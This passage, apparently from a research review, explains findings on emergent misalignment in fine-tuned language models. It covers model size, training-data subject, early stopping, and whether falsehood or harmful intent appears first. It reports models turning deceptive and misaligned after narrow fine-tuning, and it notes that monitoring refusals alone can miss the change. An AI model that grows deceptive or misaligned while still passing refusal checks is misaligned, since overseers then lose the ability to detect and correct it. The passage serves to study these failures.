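The subject of the training data also explains why a 7-billion-parameter and a 14-billion-parameter model could become misaligned even though Schreiber and Goldstein found no consistent effect below 200 billion. They found that threshold in models fine-tuned on insecure code, whereas every model they fine-tuned on medical data became misaligned. Li and colleagues offer a reason why the subject matters. They measured how close each test question was to the centre of the training data in the original model's internal representations, and found that closer questions drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations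 of model and dataset. Questions about harm and safety are presumably closer to medical advice than to code.

That would also explain why early stopping looks more promising for code than for financial advice. In the code runs, alignment scores had almost no correlation with progress on the task (0.07 on average), so a checkpoint could have learned the task without becoming misaligned. With financial advice, none of the 29 learning-rate schedules that Zhang and colleagues tried separated learning the task from misalignment. GPT-4o's result at a reduced learning rate doesn't contradict this, because it concerns code and measures task performance instead of loss.

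Even studies with similar training data disagree about whether falsehood or misalignment appears first. Park and colleagues found that falsehood came before harmful intent in medical training. In Schreiber and Goldstein's medical runs, misalignment came first in five of the six models with dates for both changes, and the dates coincided in the sixth. In Llama-3.1-70B, for example, the last safe step was 2 for alignment and 32 for truthfulness. The studies used different tests for both behaviours. A model can invent medical facts and still correctly answer TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions, while a broad alignment benchmark can detect reckless advice long before a model expresses any intent to hurt someone. The apparent order of the two changes may therefore depend on which questions the researchers chose.

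A team that monitors only refusals can miss the change entirely. Rao and colleagues saw no strong signal on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, GPT-4o refused 98.1% of such requests after fine-tuning on insecure code and 99.0% after fine-tuning on secure code. But its accuracy on a deception test fell to 26.9%, compared with 50.0% for the control.
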